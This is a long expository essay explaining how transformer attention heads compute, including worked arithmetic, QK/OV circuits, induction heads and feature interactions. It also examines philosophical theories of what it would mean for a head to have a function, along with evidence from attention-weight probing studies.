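# What Mechanistic Interpretability Can Establish About the Purposes of Attention Mechanisms

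## How attention selects information in a transformer

An attention mechanism in a neural network combines information from different positions in an input. For each input, the network computes a numerical weight for every position, then adds up the information from those positions in proportion to their weights. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) traces the idea to machine translation. Early neural translators encoded a whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), and they translated long sentences poorly. Bahdanau and colleagues let the translator use every word of the source as it produced each word of the target. In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues made attention the central operation of a new architecture, the transformer, which the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude use.

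Engineers design the structure of a transformer, but training determines what each part of its attention layers does. Researchers who study trained models nonetheless report that one attention head, the basic unit of such a layer, is "for" copying names and another is "for" finding repeated phrases. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover a network's computations from its internals. "For" can mean several things in these reports, but every meaning presupposes some account of what a head computes, and the arithmetic is fairly simple.

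### From text to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A long word such as "interpretability" may be split into two tokens, "interpret" and "ability". The model has a learned vector for each token, called an embedding. From the sequence of embeddings, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example "The best pet is a", after which "dog" and "cat" should both have high probabilities.

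*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes what happens between embedding and prediction, and much later work follows its account. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. At any depth, the residual stream at a position is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added there.

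Whatever one component adds to the residual stream stays there until another cancels it, so a component in layer 2 can directly affect one in layer 30. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Its capacity is limited. A stream may have hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, but halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber those dimensions by a hundred to one. A single head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads that write to different subspaces of the stream need not interfere with each other.

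A standard layer consists of attention heads, which operate in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each position separately. Only the heads move information from one position to another. The philosopher Levinstein, in a plain-language guide to this research, counts 9,216 heads across ChatGPT's 96 layers. The feed-forward networks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so an account of the heads alone leaves out most of the model. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the logits into probabilities.

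Developers train the whole model on one task, predicting the next token in text from a large corpus. At each position, the penalty is larger the less probability the model gave to the token that came next. An optimisation algorithm then slightly changes every parameter, including those in the attention heads' matrices, in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over billions of tokens. Beckmann and Queloz remark that we can learn little from the training task about how a model performs it.

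Engineers often call a network's learned numbers, which stay fixed once training ends, its "weights". An attention weight is instead a share between 0 and 1 that a head computes anew for each pair of positions in each text. Below, "weight" on its own always means an attention weight, and the learned numbers are called parameters.

### One head, step by step

A head has four learned matrices, for queries, keys, values and output. At a given position, it multiplies the residual stream by its query matrix to get a short vector, the query. It also multiplies the stream at each available position by its key matrix, which gives one key per position. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* uses the common description of the query as what a position is looking for and the key as what a position has to offer. This is a useful memory aid, but the head doesn't literally look for anything. It takes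 the dot product of the query with each key by multiplying them entry by entry and summing the results.

Let the query be (2, 0, 2, 0) and the keys at positions one, two and three be (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). The query's dot products with these keys are 4, 2 and 0. The head divides them by the square root of the key dimension, √4 = 2, giving scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0.

The division matters because dot products tend to be larger for vectors with more entries, and large scores make the next step nearly all-or-nothing. This hinders training because the gradient, which the optimiser uses to determine which way to move each parameter, then almost vanishes.

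Before the softmax, a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so those positions receive zero weight. The mask is needed because the model processes a whole passage at once during training. Without it, the head at position three could attend to the fourth token, which the model is supposed to predict at that position.

The head then turns the remaining scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. (Without the scaling, scores of 4, 2 and 0 would have given 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.) The weights sum to 1, apart from rounding. "Selection" is a loose word for this process, because every position the head can use gets a weight above zero.

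The head computes a value for each position by multiplying the residual stream there by its value matrix. In this example, the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their weighted sum is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33). The output matrix expands this vector to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at position three. This addition is the head's only direct effect on the model. If the stream had four dimensions, and the matrix sent the first number to the second dimension and the negative of the second number to the fourth, the head would add (0, 0.76, 0, −0.33).

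In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lightly simplified, with xᵢ for the residual stream at position i, X for the streams at all positions up to i, and d for the length of a key, the whole procedure is two lines:

aᵢ = softmax( xᵢ W_Q (X W_K)ᵀ / √d )

headᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O, summed over all positions j ≤ i

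The first line computes the weights, and the second computes the output. Textbooks often combine both steps, apart from the output matrix, into softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions. They also usually describe a layer as concatenating its heads' results and multiplying the combined result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results, which justifies talking about a single head's contribution.

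Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each block, which these formulas omit. The formulas depend on word order only through the mask, so models need another source of position information. Some add a position vector to each embedding, while others use "rotary" encodings, which rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

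In the two lines above, the query and key matrices appear only as the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, and the value and output matrices only as the product W_V W_O. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat a head as two parts. The QK circuit takes the streams at two positions and returns a score, and these scores determine where the head attends. The OV circuit takes the stream at one position and returns what the head would write if it attended only to that position.

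"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" supports the split between QK and OV circuits with a thought experiment. The model runs once while every attention weight is recorded, then runs again with the weights frozen at those values. In a model with attention layers only, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the QK circuits have already determined where information moves and the OV circuits apply fixed linear maps to it.

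Neither half is enough to determine what a head does. Two heads might both put nearly all their weight on the current token, but one might write a vector that raises the probability of that token, while the other writes a vector that subtracts the token's encoding from the stream. Plots of their attention weights would look identical. The second kind may well exist, since Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mainly to the current token and have OV matrices that look as if they write the negative of what they read, perhaps to free up space in the stream. The size of the values also matters. If the third value in the example had been (10, 10), the position with a weight of 0.09 would have contributed more than the one with 0.67.

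An OV circuit by itself is just as uninformative. A circuit that copies whatever token it receives could belong to a head that repeats the previous word or to one that retrieves a name from three pages earlier.

The split between the QK and OV circuits also limits what a head can do. In a model with a single attention layer, a head might learn to make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The QK circuit links "keep" to "in" or "at", and the OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" or "bay", but no part of the head handles all three words together. The head must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their small models and called them bugs. The cause would have been hard to guess from the models' outputs alone.

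### The induction head

The best-studied attention head with a recognisable function is the induction head, which continues repetitions. If the text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, the head raises the probability that B comes next. Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied it in larger models. Levinstein gives the example of a story that mentions a Dr. Hilty and, a sentence later, reaches "Dr." again. If "Dr." and "Hilty" are treated as one token each, the head raises the probability of "Hilty", which is a good prediction here even though the name is rare.

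This requires two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Hilty", it reads the encoding of "Dr." and writes it into a separate subspace of the residual stream. The stream at "Hilty" then encodes both the token itself and the fact that "Dr." came before it.

In the later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Dr." depends on that token. Its keys depend on what the previous-token head wrote at each position, so the key at "Hilty" matches the query, and that position gets most of the weight. The OV circuit then copies the token there, which raises the logit of "Hilty". Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition when one head's output feeds into the keys of a later head. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads they studied put their weight on the first token of the text and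 write almost nothing.

A single layer cannot do this. In the first layer, the stream at "Hilty" holds only the embedding of "Hilty" and perhaps some position information, so its key would be the same if the text had said "Mrs. Hilty". A first-layer head could attend from the second "Dr." to "Hilty" only if it had learned in training that the two words go together, which does not help with a name absent from the training data. It could instead attend from the second "Dr." to the first, since the tokens match. But the causal mask prevents the stream at the first "Dr." from containing information about later tokens at any depth. Information about "Dr." must first move forward to "Hilty", and then information about "Hilty" must move forward to the second "Dr.". Adding more heads to the same layer would not help, because they all read the stream before any of them writes to it.

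A small exception arises because tokenisers often have a single token for a name with a space in front of it, such as " Ralph", but split the same name into "R" and "alph" when the space is missing. Elhage and colleagues saw one-layer heads attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and promote "alph" as the next token. The parameters can store the connection between these tokens because it is a permanent fact about the vocabulary, whereas the connection between "Dr." and "Hilty" exists only in the text at hand.

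Because the rule works for any A and B, Olsson and colleagues could define induction heads by a test that uses random tokens instead of ordinary language. They gave the model repeated sequences of random tokens and looked for heads that attend to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and raise its probability. A head that had only learned which words tend to go together would fail this test.

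Induction does not always depend on a repeated token, and examining the QK and OV circuits separately helps to show how such cases differ from literal induction. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examines a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a piece of verse. At "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream" earlier in the poem, although no token has recurred. The largest query-side contribution to the attention score comes from a vowel sound at the end of a line, and the largest key-side contribution comes from a line break after a similar sound. The OV circuit copies the line break, as in literal induction, so the difference is only in where the head attends.

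### Positions and features

Attention picks out the relevant features of the input only indirectly. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a model encodes, usually as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. Beckmann and Queloz describe it as a dimension along which the model has learned to tell inputs apart because doing so improves its predictions. By the middle layers, the residual stream at one position may encode the token itself, the token before it, the language of the passage, the topic and many other features, all added together in one vector.

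The head assigns each position a single weight, aᵢⱼ, which multiplies the entire value vector, so the head cannot give one feature at a position a weight of 0.9 and another feature at the same position a weight of 0.1. Features help determine these weights through the query and key matrices. The value matrix favours some features over others, but it is fixed, so it passes on and suppresses the same directions in every text.

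A head can attend to a position because of information that earlier heads wrote there, rather than because of the token itself. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from that "a" back to the name of a Zambian charity and had written Zambia features into the residual stream at "a". The later head's keys were sensitive to those features. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" dropped to 0.08. The head seems to respond to a mismatch between countries, but the attention weights alone would show only a link between a country and an indefinite article.

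Attention scores can, within limits, be broken down into contributions from pairs of features. Before the softmax, a score is linear in the stream at each of the two positions. If the stream is the sum of features f₁ and f₂ at the query position, and of g₁ and g₂ at the key position, the score is the sum of four terms, one for each pair of an f with a g. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses this decomposition to examine which pairs drive a given score. For example, when a text mentions a visit to "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sue". Two interactions contribute to the scores behind this prediction. A "Mary" feature at the current position interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue", which is the induction pattern, and a feature for names of aunts and uncles interacts with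 itself across the two positions. Kamath and colleagues call even this two-part account a drastic simplification.

Their method also has gaps. The list of features comes from an auxiliary network that reconstructs the stream only approximately, and the leftover error also contributes to the score. More important, the method explains scores, but each position's attention weight depends on how its score compares with the others. Explaining why a head attended to "Sue" therefore also requires explaining why the other positions scored lower. In similar work, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the low-dimensional signals that components write at one token and that heads later use to select where to attend. The field still regards the problem as open. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* opens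 its abstract by stating that tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token are lacking.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Elhage and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to reverse engineer a trained network's computations, much as a programmer might try to recover readable source code from a compiled binary. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) credits the term to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 while working on image classifiers at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish his approach from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's output.

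Ferrando and colleagues call the language-model version of saliency input attribution. It involves either deleting a token and measuring how far the probability of the prediction falls, or computing how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in each token's embedding. In the Hilty story, deleting the first "Hilty" would presumably make the model much less likely to predict "Hilty" at the end. That result would fit an induction head and a head that repeats any surname it has seen equally well. Kamath and colleagues make the same criticism of their own earlier analysis of a sentence in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Aunt" with "Sally". That analysis had shown, in effect, that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but not why it attended there rather than to another word.

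Measures of importance can also mislead us about the mechanism. When an induction head puts almost all its weight on one position, its softmax is saturated, so small changes to the key hardly change the weight. Elhage and colleagues observe that gradient-based methods will then give little credit to the token before the attended one. In the story, that token is the first "Dr.", and the head could not have found a match without it.

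A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts that produce a result and how they produce it. Such a set of parts is usually called a "circuit", meaning a group of heads, neurons or other components that together reproduce, more or less closely, what the whole model does on a narrow task. For example, the previous-token head and the induction head form a circuit. The word is used differently for the QK and OV "circuits", which are pairs of matrices inside a single head.

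"Mechanistic" is used even more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest requires a claim about the causal steps from input to output through the model's internal representations. A broader one covers any study of a model's internals, whether or not it shows causation. The other two refer to a research community and to the whole field of interpretability. The strict sense is the most useful for claims about what a head is for, because a head whose activity merely accompanies a behaviour may contribute nothing to it. Some researchers also require a complete path from the input to the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that even the induction head is only part of such an explanation, which would also have to cover how the model recognises a text such as "ABABA" as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the right token to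 predicting it.

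## What it would mean for an attention head to have a purpose

A full account of how a machine works can leave open what the machine is for. An engineer who understood the boiler, valves and condensing steam of an early steam engine could explain why its beam rises and falls, and could see that the engine might drive a pump, without knowing whether that is its purpose. Similarly, a description of how an induction head works can leave open whether the head is for continuing repetitions.

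Philosophers disagree about what gives an artefact its function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) sorts their accounts into four kinds, which base function on designers' intentions, on users' practices and goals, on the part a component plays in a larger system (as a spam filter does in an email program), or on a history of selection and use. These accounts lead to different conclusions about the induction head, and researchers who write that a head is "for" something seldom say which account they mean.

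One way to compare the accounts is by whether they allow for malfunction. *Functions From Regulation* (2004) points out that something is wrong with a loaded stapler that will not staple, because a person designed it to staple sheets of paper together. The same is not true of a pebble that will not staple paper. If an attention head has a purpose in the stapler's sense, it should be able to fail at its job, and not merely do something else.

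### Design purpose

Bahdanau and colleagues (2014) built attention so that their translator would not have to compress a whole sentence into one vector. Vaswani and colleagues (2017) wanted a network that could process all the positions of a training text in parallel and connect any two of them in a single step. In the recurrent networks then in use, information passed from one word to the next, so connecting two words took more steps the farther apart they were. Vaswani and colleagues gave each layer several heads so that it could draw on different kinds of information from different positions at once.

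These aims set a standard for the mechanism. If a programming error removed the causal mask, the attention layer would be defective by its designers' standard.

The transformer's designers set no standard for any particular head. The heads in a layer begin training with the same structure and different random parameters, and nothing in the design assigns one head to names and another to repeated phrases. Vaswani and colleagues plotted some heads of their trained model and reported that the heads had apparently learned different tasks, some related to sentence structure. The designers had to look at the trained model to find this out, as anyone else would. Elhage and colleagues described the induction head four years after the architecture appeared.

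A head can have a design purpose in unusual cases. For example, a researcher could set a head's four matrices by hand so that it continues repeated sequences. This head might have exactly the same parameters as a trained induction head, but only the handmade one would have been designed by someone for that purpose. Inspecting the parameters would not reveal this difference.

### Causal-role function

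The philosopher Robert Cummins (1975) defined a part's function as the capacity that helps explain some capacity of the system containing it, regardless of how the part came to exist. On this account, the heart's function is to pump because its pumping helps explain how the body circulates blood. Carl Craver (2001) argued that describing a part's role in a mechanism also requires describing how the mechanism is organised, including where and when the part acts and which other parts it works with.

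The induction head fits this account well. The containing system is the model, and the capacity to be explained is predicting "Hilty" when a story about Dr. Hilty reaches "Dr." again. The previous-token head and the induction head each contribute one step. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* urges AI researchers to use discovery strategies from the life sciences to uncover the functional organisation of their systems. A circuit in the interpretability literature is roughly the kind of analysis that Cummins and Craver describe.

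A causal role is relative to the capacity someone has chosen to explain. The heads in one-layer models that promote "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also have to promote "keep … in bay". The first two effects are the heads' function and the third is a nuisance if we are explaining how the model completes idioms, but the third is the function if we are explaining how it garbles them. Cummins's definition does not favour the first explanation over the second. It also gives an induction head a causal role in repetition when the head helps a model repeat the same sentence until it runs out of space.

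Malfunction is harder to account for. The philosopher of biology Garson distinguishes "proper" functions, which a trait can fail to perform, from functions in a minimal sense, which are just activities that a structure makes possible. In the minimal sense, the kneecap's function is to permit the knee to extend. A crushed kneecap has changed and no longer supports the same activities, but it is not malfunctioning in that sense.

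Suppose further training on new data changes the previous-token head so that it no longer records which token came before. At the second "Dr.", the induction head then finds no match and does nothing useful. It has lost its causal role in continuing repetitions, but Cummins's account gives no reason to say that something has also gone wrong. Pointing out that the head used to do better, or that similar heads in other models do, brings in a standard from outside the system's present workings.

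### Selected-effect function

People often state a function to explain why something exists. For example, a parent who tells a child that the honeybee's stinger is for protecting the colony means to explain why honeybees have stingers (Garson 2012, *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*). This kind of explanation is puzzling, because a stinger must exist before it can protect anything.

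In 1973 Larry Wright suggested, roughly, that a thing's function is an effect it has that helps explain why it is there. Christopher Boorse replied with counterexamples. In one, a laboratory hose leaks a poisonous gas that knocks out every scientist who tries to mend it. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, but that is not its function. In the early 1980s Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan independently concluded that the explanation has to involve selection, which the leak did not undergo. If biologists have the history right, zebras have stripes because striped zebras attracted fewer biting flies and left more offspring than unstriped ones. Deterring flies is therefore the function of the stripes.

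This account makes malfunction easy to understand, because a trait's history determines its function and its present state determines whether it can perform that function. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, notes that on Millikan's theory a malformed heart that cannot pump is still a heart and still has the function of pumping. Interpretability researchers use "induction head" differently. Olsson and colleagues define it by a behavioural test on repeated random tokens, so a head that stops passing the test is no longer an induction head, and "broken induction head" is close to a contradiction.

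Millikan's definition, which Roloff quotes, is demanding. The item must belong to a family whose members are copies of one another, or are produced by mechanisms that are themselves copies and have the function of producing such items. One thing is a copy of another if a change in the original would have changed it in the relevant respect. Some of the item's ancestors must have had the effect in question. The relevant trait must have correlated positively with that effect, for a causal reason, across a set of things that included some without the trait. This correlation must help explain why the item exists.

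Finished models do satisfy the first part. A company that installs a model on a thousand servers copies every parameter, and if the original had been different, the copies would have been too. The company may also have chosen this model over a rival because it performed better. But the rival probably had induction heads too. If so, they don't explain the choice, because neither model lacked them. A history specific to one head can only be found within a single training run, where nothing is copied.

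*A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2016) argues that a trait need not be copied to have a function. It defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or retention within a population. Retention matters for the brain because synapses, the connections between neurons, do not reproduce. If experimenters cover one of a kitten's eyes from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. Disuse cannot explain this, because covering both eyes leaves the neurons responsive to both. The synapses that carry signals from the open eye must somehow drive out the others. The remaining synapses persist because they carry visual information, so Garson concludes that their function is to carry it.

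He argues that people accept the traditional theory because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why traits exist and allows for malfunction. He says the broader theory does all three without requiring copying, so people should accept it instead.

The difficulty is that outlasting others is not enough to give something a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but withstanding erosion is not the function of their hardness. Garson replied that rocks on a beach are not a population, because they do not affect one another's survival. Critics then imagined rocks that do, by grinding each other down in a pile, rockfall or tumbler. In response, a later paper by Garson narrowed the definition of a population to individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects because each one's use of a common resource affects the others' ability to use it. This definition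 excludes rocks in a tumbler, because they share no such resource.

Garson's revised definition answers one of Roloff's objections to the earlier version but may not answer another. Roloff objected that two species competing for the same food would count as a single population, which the words "of the same type" now rule out. Roloff also objected that the definition gives no way to draw a population's boundary. Two competing synapses in one animal depend on that animal's survival, which depends on competition with other animals of its kind, so those animals' synapses seem to belong to the population too. The revised definition does not obviously exclude them, since the food the animals share is a common resource.

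Roloff also thinks that functions gained by persistence would be marginal cases at best. Without reproduction, a trait can't spread, and it can become more common only if other individuals disappear. An individual also persists with nearly all of its properties, so it is hard to say that selection favoured any particular one.

### Whether training is a selection process

Read literally, the selected-effects theory hardly applies to ordinary language-model training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts one set of parameters. It does not try out rival versions of a head and discard the worse ones. Some other optimisation methods generate many altered copies of a network and keep the best performers, so models trained that way would have a real history of selection.

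Perhaps the population consists of the heads inside one model. They share a limited resource, the dimensions of the residual stream, and they affect each other's training. Once one head reliably promotes "Hilty" after the second "Dr.", the penalty at such places is small, so training pushes a second head less strongly toward the same job. This looks something like Garson's common resource.

Attention heads differ from the kitten's synapses in what is retained. Some of the kitten's synapses disappear because others stay, but no head disappears in ordinary training. A head that doesn't learn to continue repetitions remains in place and may learn to do something else. Training retains or loses a head's disposition to behave in a certain way. Garson does think that trial-and-error learning can be the retention of one behavioural disposition over another, but the animal in his account tries several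 behaviours before a reward favours one, whereas a head has only one set of matrices at any given moment.

Gradient descent may be closer to Hebbian strengthening, which Garson excludes from the processes that create new functions. Under Hebb's rule, neurons that often activate together become more likely to do so again. Garson says that this alone creates no new functions, because nothing competes, and can at most amplify existing ones. The analogy is imperfect, since Hebb's rule ignores whether the joint activity was beneficial, whereas gradient descent changes a head according to its effect on the prediction. Still, if Hebbian strengthening can't create functions because it lacks competition, it is hard to see why a guided adjustment without competition could.

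One clear case of selection among heads occurs when engineers shrink a trained model by deleting the heads that contribute least. If there is room for only 100 heads, keeping one means deleting another. On Garson's theory, a head that was kept because it copied names would have copying names as its function. But few of the heads that researchers have described have gone through this kind of selection.

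Roloff suggests a different route for the brain, and it seems to me the most promising one for trained networks too.

In one of Garson's examples, an octopus attacks a crab and gets hurt. Its pain receptors then weaken the connection that led to the attack, leaving the connection that leads to retreat. Roloff points out that the octopus presumably has an evolved mechanism whose function is to strengthen connections that lead to success. On Millikan's theory, a connection that this mechanism strengthens inherits a "derived" function, here causing retreat from crabs. This requires neither a population of connections nor repeated rounds of selection.

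The optimiser could take the place of that mechanism. Programmers copy optimisation code from one project to the next because it lowers prediction error, so the code plausibly has a direct function in Millikan's sense. If it does, a head that the optimiser strengthened because it raised the probability of the token after an earlier match would have the derived function of raising that probability. Garson finds derived functions a needlessly convoluted explanation of what synapses are for, but for attention heads they may work where his own theory does not. This is no objection to his theory, which he offers for biological functions and not for artefacts.

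Other philosophers do not require selection. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin grounds functions in histories of learning or selection, so training qualifies much more easily. This view can still exclude the leaking hose, because nothing corrects the leak according to how well it performs a task.

If some version of the historical account holds, heads can fail. When further training damages the previous-token head, that head can no longer do what earlier training strengthened it to do. The induction head is more like a healthy heart in a body that has lost its blood, because its own matrices are intact. It is harder to say whether the induction head has failed when a story mentions Dr. Hilty and then introduces a Dr. Moreno. At the second "Dr.", the head wrongly promotes "Hilty". It has performed its function if that function is to promote the token that followed last time,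 but it has failed if its function is to make the correct token more likely. The training history fits both descriptions, because the optimiser strengthened the head for promoting the token that followed last time on occasions when this made the correct token more likely.

### Deployment function

Hurshman (2024) argues that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions. Engineers do not write these networks' internal workings and lack the necessary beliefs about what the components do, so they cannot intend a component to do anything in particular. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, summarises this argument and replies to it. The abstract accepts that engineers are ignorant of what the components do but denies that this matters.

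The reply starts with the whole system, which has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even though its developers trained it to predict the next token. On this view, a component has its own function if what it does contributes to the system's function, so people need to have intentions about the system but not about the component.

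The abstract's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater partly because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans did not know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Forming the plates was the minerals' function because it contributed to that goal.

The example supports the claim that people can give a part a function without knowing about the part, but it is less useful for separating deployment from history. If Roman builders kept using the recipe because earlier harbours had lasted, then the minerals helped to explain why the recipe survived, and a selected-effects theorist could attribute their function to that history. A clearer example would be a head that is useful for a task nobody had in mind during training. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to tidy up its doctors' notes, and an induction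 head keeps the patients' unusual surnames correct. The head has that deployment function whatever happened in training. If the clinic starts using the model to write slogans instead, the head may lose the function without any change to its parameters.

Deployment functions are supposed to allow malfunction, which the abstract counts as their advantage over the role functions of Cummins and Craver. The clinic's system is supposed to get surnames right, so a head that stops making its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning. But if a component has a function only because it contributes, one that contributes nothing has no function to fail at. The standard for a head must therefore come from what it does on most other notes, or what it did before the damage. This standard covers a head that usually copies names and sometimes fails, but not one that never copied a name. The derived-function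 account can't count that second case as a malfunction either, because the optimiser never strengthened such a head for copying names. A malformed heart can count as defective from birth because other hearts pumped, but a head in a newly trained model has no related heads to set such a standard.

The definition covers the purposes of anyone who designs, deploys or uses the system. If a fraudster uses the clinic's model to write convincing letters, the induction head acquires the function of getting the victims' names right, and the letters go wrong when it malfunctions. That may be acceptable, since a tool used for a crime, such as a burglar's crowbar, can also malfunction. But it means one head can have many functions at once, including some that the company deploying the model would reject.

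The abstract's main argument for preferring deployment functions is that they suit the aims of interpretability research. Researchers want to predict failures and improve models for their current uses, and training may have stabilised a component in some other role. This is persuasive for someone repairing the clinic's system, but less so for someone asking why the model has an induction head at all. The clinic's use cannot explain why the head exists, because it began after the head had formed. Such an explanation is one of the three things Garson expects of a theory of function.

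### The evidence each sense requires

Evidence of design purpose comes from papers, specifications, code comments, or the testimony of whoever set the parameters, and normally no such evidence exists for a trained head.

To support a claim about a head's causal role, researchers have to intervene on what the head contributes and check whether the capacity in question changes. They also have to name the capacity and the kind of text, because a head that matters for repeated random tokens may not matter for surnames in a letter.

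To show that something a head does is a selected effect, researchers need copies of the model saved during training, and evidence that the effect was lowering the penalty while the optimiser was strengthening the head. Interventions on the finished model are not enough, because a head may now be useful in a way that had nothing to do with its formation. A more direct test would be to train the model again from the same starting point on text without the repetitions, and see whether the head still forms. Biologists seldom have such good evidence. Garson observes that the evolutionary history of many brain features is largely unknown, which makes their functions hard to establish on the traditional theory. A developer can save a model's training history and rerun it, but outsiders can study that history only if the developer releases the saved copies or enough detail to repeat the training.

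Deployment functions depend first on what people use the system for, which researchers cannot learn by examining the model. Once they know the use, they have to intervene on the head while running the model on inputs typical of that use. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) holds that assessing whether a deep network fulfils its function requires taking it apart into components. This seems too strong for the system as a whole, since the clinic can find out whether the model gets surnames right by checking the notes. The clinic needs to take the model apart when it wants to know which head is responsible for the correct or incorrect names.

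## What attention weights show when they are simply read

The easiest way to study a head is to run text through the model, record the attention weights and look for a pattern. This doesn't change the model and needs little more than a plotting tool. Many claims about what heads are for began with such plots.

### Heads that track grammar

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) made the early case for reading attention weights directly in *What Does BERT Look At?* BERT is a transformer trained mainly to fill in words masked out of a text. It has no causal mask, so its heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. The version they studied has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers.

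Clark and colleagues tested how well each head's attention weights predicted grammatical links. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's prediction and checked it against newspaper sentences with annotated grammar. In "She baked a cake", "cake" is the direct object of "baked", so a head that tracks direct objects should attend from "cake" to "baked". Some links are easy to predict because grammatical partners often stand close together, so the researchers compared each head with the best fixed-position rule, such as "always choose the word two places to the left".

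| Grammatical link | Best head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary to verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive to noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Subject to verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifier to noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All links together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The 47-point lead on direct objects is hard to attribute to luck, but the 0.2-point lead on noun modifiers means nothing, especially since the table gives the best of 144 heads for each link. No single head was good at grammar as a whole. The possessive score also depends on the researchers' decision to count the head as correct when it linked the "'s" to the noun, although the annotators had linked the possessor.

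Another head connects different mentions of the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention with the same main word was right in 52% of cases, and a four-step system of handwritten rules in 69%.

To measure what the heads encode jointly, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the weights of all 144 heads together with standard word vectors. It identified the right grammatical partner for 77% of words. A classifier given word vectors and distances, but no attention weights, scored 58%. With attention weights from a BERT whose parameters were random except for its embeddings, the score was 30%, so the grammatical information in the weights came from training.

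BERT's attention weights carry information about grammar that the distance between words does not explain, even though BERT was trained without grammatical labels. The weights do not show what the heads output, so the direct-object head might copy the verb's identity to the object or record only that the object has a verb.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Other researchers used attention weights to explain single predictions. For example, they shaded the words of a film review by weight and presented the darkest words as the reason a model had judged the review negative. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether such explanations could be right.

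The experiments mostly used bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news stories by topic, detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about a passage.

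If attention weights explained predictions, predictions should be most sensitive to the words with the largest weights. Jain and Wallace measured sensitivity with gradients and by deleting one word at a time. They compared the word rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Between attention and gradients, tau averaged 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. In a simpler model that encoded each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both. On nearly every dataset, gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. Noise from irrelevant words should have lowered that agreement too, so it probably doesn't explain the low scores.

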